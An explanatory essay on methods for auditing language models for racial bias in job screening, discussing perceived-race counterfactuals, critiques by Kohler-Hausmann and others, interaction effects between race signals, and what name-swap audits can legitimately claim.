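*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying how a decision-maker's perception of race affects the decision. A researcher can't change a job applicant's race, but can change what the employer believes it to be. Everything that happened before she applied stays fixed, including the effects of her race on her education and career. A language model suits this approach because researchers can run it twice on the same application.

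One limitation, which Kohler-Hausmann points out, is that the approach excludes by design any effect of race on the applicant's qualifications before the employer saw them. It also assumes that how a decision-maker comes to perceive race doesn't matter. The difference in responses to explicit statements and indirect cues suggests that this is false for at least some language models, so "if the model had perceived her as White" can describe more than one intervention. Researchers also control only the signal, not what the model infers from it.

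These distinctions can matter in court. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with "disparate treatment", a legal category of discrimination. If the two are the same, a study of that effect could establish or discredit a disparate treatment claim.

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) suggest dividing race into elements and studying those that can be changed, such as a name, neighbourhood or dialect. This describes the audits better than treating race as a single variable does. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the metaphor assumes each element would have the same effects outside the bundle.

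Suppose a screening program deducts 2 points for a Black-sounding name alone, 2 for a historically Black college alone, and 10 for both together. Testing each element separately gives a total effect of 4 points and misses the other 6. Researchers can find them by testing the elements in combination, so the objection doesn't rule out the method. But there are a great many combinations, and researchers can't be certain that their list of elements is complete.

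The most cautious option is to claim only that the system responds to the name. Rerunning the model with a different name can show whether it would have offered a rejected applicant an interview, and this requires no theory of race. That result may be all she needs for a complaint, since her name has nothing to do with whether she can do the job. To claim that the model responded to race, researchers would need many names from each group, comparisons between names within a group, and some control for class.

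The cautious claim also limits what we can conclude from a reassuring result. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable response to names, but they warn that this may not hold for race conveyed by dialect, photographs or explicit statements. If the model took its cue from an applicant's alumni network, detecting that would require a different test.
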